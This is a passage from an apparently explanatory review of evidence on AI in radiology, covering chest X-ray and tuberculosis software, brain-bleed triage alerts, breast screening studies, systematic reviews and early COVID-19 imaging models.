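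The AI and the radiologists often missed different findings, which Steiner and Shetty took as a reason to combine the two. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026), a Turkish study, compared a commercial AI with one emergency physician in 920 patients who had also had a CT scan, and found that they too often missed different findings. Counting a finding if either the AI or the physician reported it raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

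### Four commercial products on Danish hospital patients

Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen and colleagues tested four AI products on chest X-rays taken in 2020 of 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023). The patients' median age was 72. The products came from Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The study compared their results with the reports that 72 radiologists had written for the patients' doctors at the time. Two chest specialists, with a third to settle disagreements, decided what each X-ray showed, and they could look at the patient's earlier and later scans.

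The products detected 72–91% of airspace disease, 63–90% of pneumothoraces and 62–95% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), rates comparable to the radiologists', but they raised many more false alarms. When a radiologist reported a pneumothorax, it was real 96% of the time, against 56–86% for the products. For airspace disease, only 40–50% of the AI's positive findings were right, a rate Plesner considered too low for an AI system to work on its own.

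Most of the errors came from patients with several abnormalities. The products' specificity for airspace disease was 85–96% on X-rays with no more than one finding but 27–69% on those with four or more. About a quarter of the patients without airspace disease had four or more findings. All four products mistook one patient's scarred lungs for airspace disease and a fold of skin for a pneumothorax. Lunit's 2019 test could not have revealed this problem because it included only normal X-rays and X-rays showing a single disease.

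The radiologists had the patient's history and earlier images, as clinical readers usually do, so the study does not show whether they or the AI would read an isolated image better. The reference standard also still relied on radiologists' judgement, but those radiologists had access to later scans, which made it more reliable than a panel's view of one image.

### Randomised trials of AI help

Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, tested commercial AI software in a working clinic. They randomly assigned 10,476 people who came for a health check to have their X-ray read with or without the software. One of three radiologists, all with at least 13 years' experience, read each image. They counted "actionable" nodules, meaning nodules large enough to need prompt follow-up, if a CT scan within three months confirmed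 them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,238 | 5,238 |
| X-rays reported as positive | 122 | 100 |
| False referrals | 56 | 56 |
| Actionable nodules detected | 31 | 13 |
| Cancerous nodules detected | 8 | 0 |

With AI, the radiologists detected more than twice as many actionable nodules without sending more people for unnecessary tests. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the radiologists without AI probably missed several. In an editorial reported by AuntMinnie, the American radiologist William Auffermann noted that 1.1% of the X-rays showed an actionable nodule, whereas nearly 50% of the cases in some test sets are abnormal. At that rate, each group had nearly 60 X-rays with actionable nodules, so the radiologists still missed almost half of them with AI and about three quarters without it.

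The Korean trial of AI on chest CT had the opposite result, with twice as many follow-up recommendations and no cancers. A likely reason is that radiologists can already see most nodules on CT, so the software mainly adds small, harmless ones. On an X-ray, by contrast, ribs or the heart can hide a nodule a centimetre wide.

Britain's LungIMPACT trial tested a different use of AI, moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. General practitioners there often order a chest X-ray as the first test for lung cancer, and the image may wait days for a report. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS hospital trusts. The AI reordered the queue on randomly chosen days, but its findings were available every day, so the trial tested only the effect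 of the reordering.

| Median time from X-ray | AI prioritisation on | AI prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

With AI prioritisation, reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get CT scans or diagnoses any earlier. The hospitals had too few scanners and staff to act on the quicker reports, and only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a radiographer read the X-ray at once and sent suspicious cases straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to pay for AI prioritisation in this setting.

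In the trial, the AI and the radiology reports disagreed on 30.3% of X-rays. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

Of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had flagged 503 X-rays as abnormal and radiologists had flagged 472. In 53 cases only the AI had flagged the X-ray, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged it. Some of them might have been diagnosed earlier if the radiologist had accepted the AI's finding, but accepting its findings would also have led to many false alarms. When the two disagreed about a nodule, the AI was wrong more than four times as often as it was right.

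Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that AI analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one in every 2,400 images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many healthy people had further tests to find them.

Evidence that AI saves time is mixed. In one study of 18,680 X-rays, AI shortened reading by 1.5 seconds per image, and only when it found nothing wrong, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Newer systems write a draft report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one in three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients, one starting from an AI draft and the other from scratch.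 The drafts cut the average time from 148 to 121 seconds, and experts rated the reports slightly higher for quality. A senior radiologist corrected every report before the hospital used it, and the main outcomes did not include missed disease.

### Tuberculosis software against radiologists in Nepal and Cameroon

Tuberculosis programmes use chest X-rays to decide who needs a sputum test, usually Xpert MTB/RIF, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Researchers can therefore check an X-ray reader against a laboratory result instead of a radiologist's opinion.

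*Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* (Qin, Sander and colleagues, 2019) compared three products on X-rays from 1,196 outpatients in Nepal and Cameroon: CAD4TB from the Netherlands, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, and Lunit's chest software. Everyone had a sputum test, and 109 tested positive. Two groups of radiologists in each country had read the X-rays. Qin and colleagues set each product's threshold to match each group's sensitivity, then compared specificities.

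| Human readers | Their sensitivity | Their specificity | CAD4TB | Lunit | qXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, senior radiologist | 96% | 48% | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| Nepal, junior radiologists | 87% | 69% | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| Cameroon, local radiologist | 80% | 74% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Cameroon, remote reading company | 80% | 74% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The software's specificity was higher in every comparison, and the difference was significant in all but the one between CAD4TB and the junior radiologists in Nepal. The comparisons were somewhat unfair to the human readers because they had marked an X-ray as abnormal if they saw any lung abnormality, whether or not it looked like tuberculosis, while the software's score was specific to tuberculosis. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same images they used for the test. The Cameroonian figures are based on only 15 people with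 the disease.

Some errors came from the limits of X-rays themselves. With thresholds set for 95% sensitivity, at least one product missed eight of the patients with tuberculosis, and both groups of human readers had also called five of these patients' X-rays normal.

### The WHO recommendation

In 2019, WHO had made no recommendation on software that interprets chest X-rays for tuberculosis because it had too little evidence. Its revised 2021 screening guidelines, described in *Advancing tuberculosis management*, allow programmes to use the software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays in screening and triage for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

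Later that year, Qin and colleagues published a much larger test in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They ran five products on the X-rays of 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five were more accurate than the three radiologists who read the same images. The products' AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, but only qXR and CAD4TB reached 70% specificity at 90% sensitivity, WHO's minimum for a triage test. The products did worse in people over 60 and in those who had had tuberculosis before, probably because old scars can look like active disease.

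No such recommendation exists for general chest X-rays, and the difference largely reflects what the software replaces. In Denmark, the alternative was a radiologist who knew the patient's history, while in much of the world it is a long wait or no reading at all. Low-income countries have 1.9 radiologists per million people, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries, according to Bai and colleagues.

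Mistakes also do less harm in tuberculosis screening. The software only has to decide whether someone should have a sputum test, so a false alarm caused by an unusual scar or a mild pneumonia may lead to an unnecessary sputum test, but not to a CT scan or a biopsy. Triage is still useful because sputum tests are expensive for a programme that screens thousands of people. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* summarises a modelling study of a clinic in Karachi, which estimated that AI triage would cut costs by 19–37%.

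### Setting a threshold locally

Qin and colleagues found that CAD4TB needed different thresholds at their two sites. At a threshold score of 63, the software caught 95% of tuberculosis cases in Nepal but only 67% (10 of 15) in Cameroon. Catching 14 of the 15 required lowering the threshold to 48. At least six of the 15 also had HIV, which can make tuberculosis look less typical on an X-ray and may explain their group's lower scores, but the numbers are too small to show that it did.

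The reduction in sputum tests highlighted in the paper also depends on the site. Across both countries combined, using the software could avoid two thirds of the tests and still catch at least 95% of cases. The table shows CAD4TB's results in each country.

| Sputum tests avoided | Nepal: threshold | Nepal: sensitivity | Cameroon: threshold | Cameroon: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55 | 98% | 45 | 93% |
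| Two thirds | 73 | 81% | 47 | 93% |
| Three quarters | 80 | 70% | 50 | 87% |

In Nepal, avoiding two thirds of the tests would have meant missing about one case in five. The other two products did somewhat better there, with sensitivities of 87% and 90%, but neither reached 95%. Nearly a fifth of the Nepalese patients had tuberculosis, and many of those without it also had high scores, so the software could safely rule out fewer people.

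To set its own threshold, a programme has to give both an X-ray and a sputum test to a sample of the people it serves, whatever score the software gives them. It then finds the score that most of the confirmed cases exceed and counts how many people without tuberculosis also exceed it, since each of them will need a sputum test. If the programme can't afford that many tests, it has to raise the threshold and miss more cases.

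The sample has to be large. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 people with confirmed tuberculosis, which means testing about 770 people at the Nepalese rate of disease and more than 6,000 at the Cameroonian rate. A new version of the software may score the same X-rays differently, so the programme may have to repeat the measurement after an update.

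## Bleeding in the brain on head CT

A head injury or a burst blood vessel can cause bleeding inside the skull. Between 35% and 52% of patients with acute bleeding die within 30 days, according to *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*. Doctors usually look for it with a CT scan, which also guides stroke treatment. If a clot is blocking an artery, a clot-dissolving drug can help within about 3 to 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, but doctors must first rule out bleeding, which the drug would make worse.

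Kuo, Häne and colleagues reported in *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography* (2019) that a deep-learning system from the University of California detected bleeding about as accurately as radiologists. Hospitals mostly use such software to alert radiologists to the scans they should read next. The clinical studies below tested commercial products, mainly one from the Israeli company Aidoc, rather than the University of California system. A small randomised trial found much faster reporting with alerts, but several larger before-and-after studies found no gain.

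### The 2019 test against four radiologists

A head CT is a stack of about 30 images with more than a million pixels in all, and a small bleed may cover only about 100 pixels. Kuo and colleagues trained their system on 4,396 scans from the University of California, San Francisco, and affiliated hospitals, 1,131 of which showed bleeding. The labels marked the blood pixel by pixel, and two neuroradiologists verified them. Because these labels show exactly where the blood is, the network can learn from fewer scans than it would need if each label recorded only whether there was blood somewhere in the stack.

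The network processes one patch of an image at a time, along with the images directly above and below. It estimates the probability of bleeding for each pixel and for the patch, and the highest patch score becomes the score for the whole scan. Patches worked better than whole images, possibly because a network given whole images can learn irrelevant details when it has few training scans.

The test set had 200 scans from the same hospitals, 25 of them (one in eight) with acute bleeding. That is close to the rate in many hospitals, whereas most reader studies include a much higher share of positive scans. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the right answer for each scan. Four radiologists with 4 to 16 years' experience then read all 200 without a time limit.

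The system's AUC was 0.991, and it did better than two of the four radiologists. At a lenient threshold it caught all 25 bleeds with a specificity of 87%. At a stricter one it missed one bleed and raised four false alarms among the 175 scans without acute bleeding. One false alarm was a scan with blood that the neuroradiologists had judged to be old.

The system caught four bleeds that were each missed by two of the four radiologists, and a fifth that all four missed. Those 12 misses in 100 readings of scans with bleeding mean the radiologists' average sensitivity was at most 88%. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that these bleeds were tiny and more likely to stay stable than to cause serious harm. A tiny bleed can still be dangerous if the patient takes blood thinners or is about to receive a clot-dissolving drug.

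### What 25 bleeds can establish

The system caught all 25 bleeds, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity of 86% to 100%. The result is therefore compatible with a system that misses nearly one bleed in seven. The lower limit is the sensitivity p at which the chance of catching 25 bleeds in a row, p²⁵, falls to 2.5%, so p = 0.025^(1/25), or 0.863. At the stricter threshold, where the system caught 24 of the 25 bleeds, the interval runs from about 80% to 99.9%.

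A system would have to catch about 370 bleeds in a row to show that its sensitivity exceeds 99%. That would take nearly 3,000 scans if bleeding were as common as in this test set.

The team chose the lenient threshold from the test results, as the strictest one that caught all 25 bleeds. A 26th bleed from the same hospitals would have a 1 in 26 chance of scoring lower than all the others, so the threshold should miss about 4% of bleeds on average.

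The comparison with the radiologists is equally uncertain, because detecting or missing a single bleed changes a reader's sensitivity by 4 percentage points. A different set of 200 scans could easily have put the system ahead of all four radiologists or only one. The study also had no external validation. All 25 bleeds in the test came from Siemens machines, whereas most of those in the training data came from GE machines, so the system can't have succeeded just by learning which machine produced more of the scans with bleeding. But Kuo and colleagues note that other hospitals use different scanner settings, and that the system still had to be shown to work with them.

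### Alerts that reorder the queue

A radiologist needs about 8 to 14 minutes to read a head CT, but the average time from ordering a scan to the final report in emergency departments is 5.9 hours, according to *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*. Much of that time is waiting, and triage software is designed to shorten the wait for the patients who need treatment most. It analyses each scan on arrival, and if it finds signs of possible bleeding, it shows the radiologist a pop-up, marks the scan in the worklist or moves it to the front of the queue. Singapore General Hospital recently introduced iScreen, which analyses brain scans within minutes (Yap, 2026, *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*).

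Triage differs from diagnosis because a radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the patient waits the normal time, or slightly longer because other scans have moved ahead. If it raises a false alarm, a radiologist reads a scan without a bleed earlier than necessary. The software can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than the radiologist, but only when scans are waiting to be read.

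Suppose one radiologist takes an average of S minutes per scan and is busy for a share ρ of the time. In a simple model with random arrivals and exponentially distributed reading times, the average wait is ρS ÷ (1 − ρ). If software flags a share f of the scans and the radiologist always reads those next, a flagged scan waits ρS ÷ (1 − fρ) on average, and an unflagged scan waits ρS ÷ [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]. The table shows the average waits when each scan takes ten minutes and the software flags 15% of them.

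| | Radiologist busy 80% of the time | Radiologist busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan, without software | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Flagged scan | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Unflagged scan | 45 minutes | 11 minutes |

The software saves a flagged patient half an hour in the busy department and about five minutes in the quiet one. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), by FDA researchers using more detailed models, also found that triage helps most in busy, short-staffed departments.

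Triage also makes unflagged patients wait longer, and some of them are urgent. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated a department with one program for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and the skull. Neither program covered subarachnoid bleeding, which spreads over the brain's surface. Patients with it waited significantly longer, although their condition was ranked as more urgent than subdural bleeding in the model.

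### How many alerts are false

As with screening, the share of alerts that are false depends on how common the condition is. Mastrianni and colleagues averaged the published accuracy of 12 FDA-cleared programs that detect brain bleeding and got 93.6% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. The table applies these averages to 1,000 scans in three settings. The bleeding rates for the two trauma groups come from *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, and the 2% rate is hypothetical.

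| | Major trauma | Minor trauma | Hospital with little bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 384 (38.4%) | 96 (9.6%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correct alerts | 359 | 90 | 19 |
| False alerts | 41 | 60 | 65 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 10% | 40% | 78% |

In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) tested Aidoc's program at a single Melbourne hospital and also found a larger share of false alerts where bleeding was less common. Among emergency patients, 6% of whom had bleeding, 25 of 71 alerts were false (35%). Among inpatients, about 31% of whom had bleeding, 9 of 136 were false (7%).

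The inpatient alerts were more accurate but often less useful. Many came from follow-up scans of bleeds the doctors already knew about, and inpatients accounted for more than 60% of all alerts. The radiologists complained about these repeat alerts, and Aidoc later added a label for patients whose scans the program had flagged in the previous seven days.

### Whether reports came sooner

The only randomised comparison among these clinical studies comes from the University of Rochester in New York State. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, ran Aidoc's program on 620 consecutive head scans over 14 days. When the program detected bleeding, the hospital's computers either marked the scan in the radiologists' worklist or hid the result, with a 50% chance of each. A radiologist who saw no mark couldn't tell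 whether the program had found nothing or the computers had hidden its result.

The program flagged 122 scans, 17 of them wrongly, with a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 96.7%. The first report took an average of 73 minutes for the 66 scans with a visible mark and 132 minutes for the 56 without one. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. But the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 143 and 193 minutes. A two-sided 95% confidence interval for the 59-minute saving runs from about 3 minutes slower to 121 minutes faster, so the trial is encouraging but not conclusive.

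A much larger prospective study, which was not randomised, found no benefit. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), Cody Savage and colleagues compared 3,716 scans that radiologists read without AI in mid-2021 with 6,238 that they read with it later that year. The study tested Aidoc's program at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, according to *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* in Radiology Business. The program showed its results in a pop-up window.

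| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Mean time to report a scan with bleeding | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the loss of specificity was statistically significant. It amounts to about five more false reports of bleeding per 1,000 scans without bleeding. The radiologists had almost no room to improve their sensitivity, which was far above 88%, the most that Kuo's four readers could have reached. Part of that gap may come from the reference standard. A panel reviewed every scan on which the AI and the report disagreed but only some of the others, so some scans with tiny bleeds that both missed were probably counted as negative.

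A hospital in Basel also found little change. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,450 emergency patients seen before and after the hospital installed Aidoc's pop-up alerts. The average report took 60 minutes before and 63 after, according to Yee, in *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*. Radiologists there phone the emergency department before they write the report, and the average time to that call fell from 70 minutes to 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program detected 87.2% of bleeds overall but only 69.2% of subdural ones.

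In Melbourne, reporting time for scans with bleeding rose from 67 to 80 minutes after the hospital installed the program. It also rose for scans without bleeding, from 91 to 133 minutes, so something other than the alerts had probably changed. Such changes can affect any before-and-after comparison, including the favourable ones. In Davis and colleagues' study of 24,996 scans, average reporting time fell from 67 to 59 minutes, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*.

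### Why the results differ

How the software delivers its alert seems to matter. O'Neill and colleagues introduced a bleeding detector at a busy academic hospital in three stages between 2017 and 2019, and their results appear in a listing for Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*. Neither a pop-up nor a mark in the worklist affected waiting time. When radiologists used the marks to reorder the queue, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5, after adjustment for queue length. The lack of effect from pop-ups may explain the results in Basel and Birmingham, where the software used them. It does not explain the Rochester trial, in which a mark in the worklist was apparently enough.

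The program in Melbourne ran on separate computers rather than on each radiologist's workstation. Nine of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey never used it, and others looked at it only after reading the scan. The emergency department already had its own reporting room, where doctors told radiologists which patients to put first. The radiologists said the software solved a problem "that the department does not currently have".

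Software that flags suspected bleeds shortens waits most for patients whose doctors had not marked the scan as urgent. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) measured how long scans waited before a radiologist opened them. For outpatients, the median was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 for the others, although only 39 outpatient scans were flagged. For emergency patients, the medians were 14 and 16 minutes. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani and colleagues, 2018), the software moved flagged routine scans up the queue without telling the radiologists. The median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19, according to *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*.

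The length of the queue matters too. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined AI alerts for a different emergency, blood clots in the lungs, at the University of Chicago. During working hours, reports on scans with a clot came an average of 22 minutes sooner after the hospital introduced the alerts. On nights, weekends and holidays, when scans arrived less often, they came 3 minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

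### Catching missed bleeds and helping patients

The same software can also check for bleeds that radiologists have missed. Zia and colleagues ran it on 2,916 scans from before the Melbourne hospital installed it, and it flagged 20 that the radiologists had reported as clear. Ten of the alerts were false, and most of the others were for bleeds covered in another report, expected effects of surgery, or bleeds that had since resolved. Only two patients had a missed bleed and no follow-up scan, and neither suffered lasting harm. At that rate, a hospital performing 20,000 head scans a year would find about 14 such bleeds.

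There is little evidence that faster alerts improve patients' health. In Basel, the death rate among patients with bleeding was 16.4% before the hospital introduced the software and 16.8% afterwards, and the average time until the emergency department consulted another specialist hardly changed (166 minutes against 163). Similarly, the British chest X-ray trial led to faster reports but no earlier diagnoses.

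Other hospitals have reported shorter stays. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which hospital stays for patients with bleeding fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after AI triage was introduced. In the study by Davis and colleagues, the average emergency department stay for patients without bleeding fell by 46 minutes. Neither study randomised patients, and a report arriving eight minutes sooner is unlikely to explain the whole 46-minute reduction.

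## What the systematic reviews found, and the COVID-19 models

The studies described so far are a small part of the literature. In *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021) found 503 papers published up to January 2020 that reported how accurately a deep-learning system identified disease in medical images. Other teams wrote systematic reviews, collecting every study that met fixed criteria and judging its quality, to find out how well AI compared with doctors. They found that most of the comparisons were too weak to settle the question. In 2020, hundreds of hurried papers on COVID-19 showed how badly such comparisons can go wrong.

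### Two reviews across medicine

Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, screened 31,587 records and kept 82 studies. The review covered any disease that doctors diagnose from images, so only some of the studies concerned radiology. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100% and their specificity from 38.9% to 100%. Only 25 studies tested a system on patients outside the data used to build it, and only 14 of those also had clinicians assess the same patients.

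In those 14 studies, deep learning had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the clinicians. Liu and colleagues concluded that the two performed equivalently, but warned that few studies had made the comparison properly and that poor reporting made the results hard to interpret.

The evidence for equivalence is weaker than the matching percentages suggest. Where a study reported several results, the pooled figures use the most accurate one. A hospital has to choose its software and threshold before it knows which will do best, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The confidence intervals are also wide. The interval for deep learning's specificity runs from 85.1% to 96.4%, which means between 4 and 15 false alarms per 100 healthy people. That range includes both usable and unusable systems for breast screening.

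In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined how researchers had designed and reported studies comparing AI with clinicians. They found 81 non-randomised studies that tested deep learning against at least one expert. The largest share was in radiology, followed by eye and skin diseases.

| | Studies, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Radiology | 36 |
| Prospective | 9 |
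| Tested as part of live clinical work | 6 |
| High risk of bias | 58 |
| Abstract describes the AI as at least comparable to clinicians | 61 |
| Abstract says prospective trials are still needed | 9 |
| Data publicly available | 4 |
| Code available | 6 |

In 23 of the abstracts, the researchers described the AI as superior without mentioning that prospective trials were still needed. In seven papers, the researchers suggested that doctors could already use the algorithm, although they had tested it prospectively in a real clinic in only two of the seven.

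The typical study was also small. The median test set had 337 cases, and the median proportion with the disease was 44%. A study with both values would have about 148 diseased cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 87% to within about 5 percentage points. The median number of experts was four, too few to represent a profession whose members differ as much as radiologists do.

The bias ratings came from PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models. Most of the ratings of high risk were due to problems in the analysis, such as having too few participants, leaving some of them out, or not allowing for overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work as well on new cases. Nagendran and colleagues note that the checklist was designed for conventional statistical models and that reviewers may judge the same study differently. A study rated at high risk of bias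 may still have a correct result.

The search found ten registered randomised trials across all of medical imaging. Eight were in gastroenterology and one was in radiology, a trial of breast ultrasound planned for 300 patients. Only two trials had published results. One, in Chinese eye clinics, tested a system for diagnosing cataracts in children. The system had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised test, but in the trial it was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants. In the other trial, software that pointed out polyps during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 20% to 29%.

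Both teams stopped searching in June 2019, before Google's mammography paper and most of the others in this field had appeared. They searched nearly the same years for similar studies, so their reviews probably include many of the same studies and do not count as independent evidence.

### Breast screening: 34 of 36 systems

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British government on screening, commissioned a stricter review. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) included only tests on mammograms from centres that had not supplied the training data. It also left out simulations of how AI and radiologists might work together, because these rest on guesses about how radiologists would behave. Twelve studies qualified, with 131,822 women in total, and none was prospective.

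Three of the studies compared AI with the decisions radiologists had originally made in the clinic. Of the 36 systems in these studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists reaching a decision together. In five small laboratory studies, all five systems did better than the average radiologist. Those five studies included 1,086 women in total, 48% of whom had cancer.

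The 36 systems appear to be the 31 programs in the DREAM contest, the ensemble built from the best of them, the three commercial products tested in Stockholm, and Google's system. The contest therefore accounts for 32 of the 34 that did not beat a single radiologist, and many of its entries were little better than guessing. The other four systems are closer to what a hospital might buy, and two of them beat a single radiologist. One was Lunit's product. The other was Google's, which was compared with American radiologists whose accuracy Freeman and colleagues considered lower than usual for clinical practice. A fairer summary than "34 out of 36" is that the best systems of 2020 were about as good as one radiologist but not as good as two.

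Freeman and colleagues also examined using AI to clear the most clearly normal mammograms. In three studies, software classified 53%, 45% and 50% of the women as low risk, and these groups included 10%, 4% and 0%, respectively, of the cancers that radiologists had found. The researchers had fixed the software's threshold in advance in only one of the twelve studies. The team concluded that AI was not specific enough to replace double reading and that only prospective studies could show its effect.

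### Why the lead disappears in real screening

*Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand and Baltzer, 2023) pooled 16 studies covering 1.1 million examinations. It separated reader studies from studies that used radiologists' past clinical decisions. Tomosynthesis, in the last row, is a three-dimensional form of mammography.

| Studies pooled | Number | AI, AUC | Radiologists, AUC |
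|---|---|---|---|
| Reader studies, standard mammograms | 6 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Past clinical decisions, standard mammograms | 7 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Tomosynthesis, mostly reader studies | 4 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The AI's score hardly changes between the first two rows, while the radiologists' score rises from 0.81 to 0.96. The AI's lead in reader studies was statistically significant, but its deficit against clinical decisions was not (p = 0.152), so the pooled data do not show that radiologists were better. The 0.96 is also approximate, because Yoon and colleagues had only recall decisions and had to fit a curve across studies that varied enormously.

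Laboratory conditions probably explain part of the radiologists' lower score in the reader studies. Some of the clinical decisions also came from two radiologists, which is a higher standard than the average of several people reading alone. But the clinical comparison is also biased in the radiologists' favour, because their own recalls led to the biopsies.

The Danish study by Kühl and colleagues shows how this last bias works. They ran an AI on 249,402 screening examinations, set its threshold to match the first reader's specificity, and counted the cancers that the AI and the first reader each flagged.

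| | All cancers | Flagged by first reader | Flagged by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,476 | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Interval cancers | 557 | 39 | 117 |
| Total | 2,033 | 1,291 | 1,273 |

The AI did worse than the first reader on cancers found at screening and three times as well on interval cancers. The definitions partly explain both gaps, because a cancer counts as found at screening if radiologists recalled the woman and as an interval cancer if they did not. The totals are nearly equal, but the AI and the first reader flagged partly different cancers, which suggests that a programme could gain by combining them. A German study of more than a million mammograms, described in *ESR Essentials*, also supports combining them. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but it did better than they did when it handled only the cases in which it was most confident and left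 the rest to them.

In the later Swedish studies, the one in Stockholm and the randomised trial, combinations of AI and radiologists found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did, with much less reading. These results supersede the 2021 review's conclusion that AI could not take over any of the work of double reading, but they fit the rest of the review well because radiologists still decided whom to recall in both studies. The review's decision to leave out simulations also looks wise, since the London arbitrators removed almost all of the extra detections expected from Google's system.

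A newer meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found almost no average effect. It pooled 13 studies with about a million screening examinations, and reading with AI detected 1% more cancers than double reading, with the same recall rate. The reviewers' search ended in January 2024, before the full Swedish results and the German study of Vara's software came out. They also included simulations and retrospective studies as well as prospective ones, and because the procedures differed so much, the average is weak evidence about any one of them.

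### COVID-19: radiologist-level results within months

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce and slow, while most hospitals could take a chest X-ray or CT scan within minutes. Researchers quickly built systems to detect the disease in these images, and several reported that their systems matched radiologists.

In *Artificial intelligence–enabled rapid diagnosis of patients with COVID-19*, Xueyan Mei and colleagues (2020) described a system that combined chest CT scans with patients' symptoms, blood tests and history of exposure to the virus. On 279 test patients, it had an AUC of 0.92 and was at least as sensitive as a senior chest radiologist. It also identified 17 of 25 infected patients whose CT scans looked normal, while radiologists had classified all 25 as negative. Much of that success may have come from the information other than the scans, since radiologists could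 see nothing abnormal in them. Exposure history was probably a strong clue while the outbreak was concentrated in a few places, and would have become weaker as the virus spread.

Harrison Bai and colleagues (2020) gave their system a harder task in *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia of Other Origin at Chest CT*. It was 96% accurate, compared with an average of 85% for six radiologists, who reached 90% with its help. On a separate set of patients, the system's accuracy fell to 87%. The COVID-19 scans came from ten hospitals in early 2020, and those of other pneumonias came from three hospitals between 2017 and 2019. A network could therefore have scored well by learning to tell the hospitals or the years apart, and the results do not show whether this one did.

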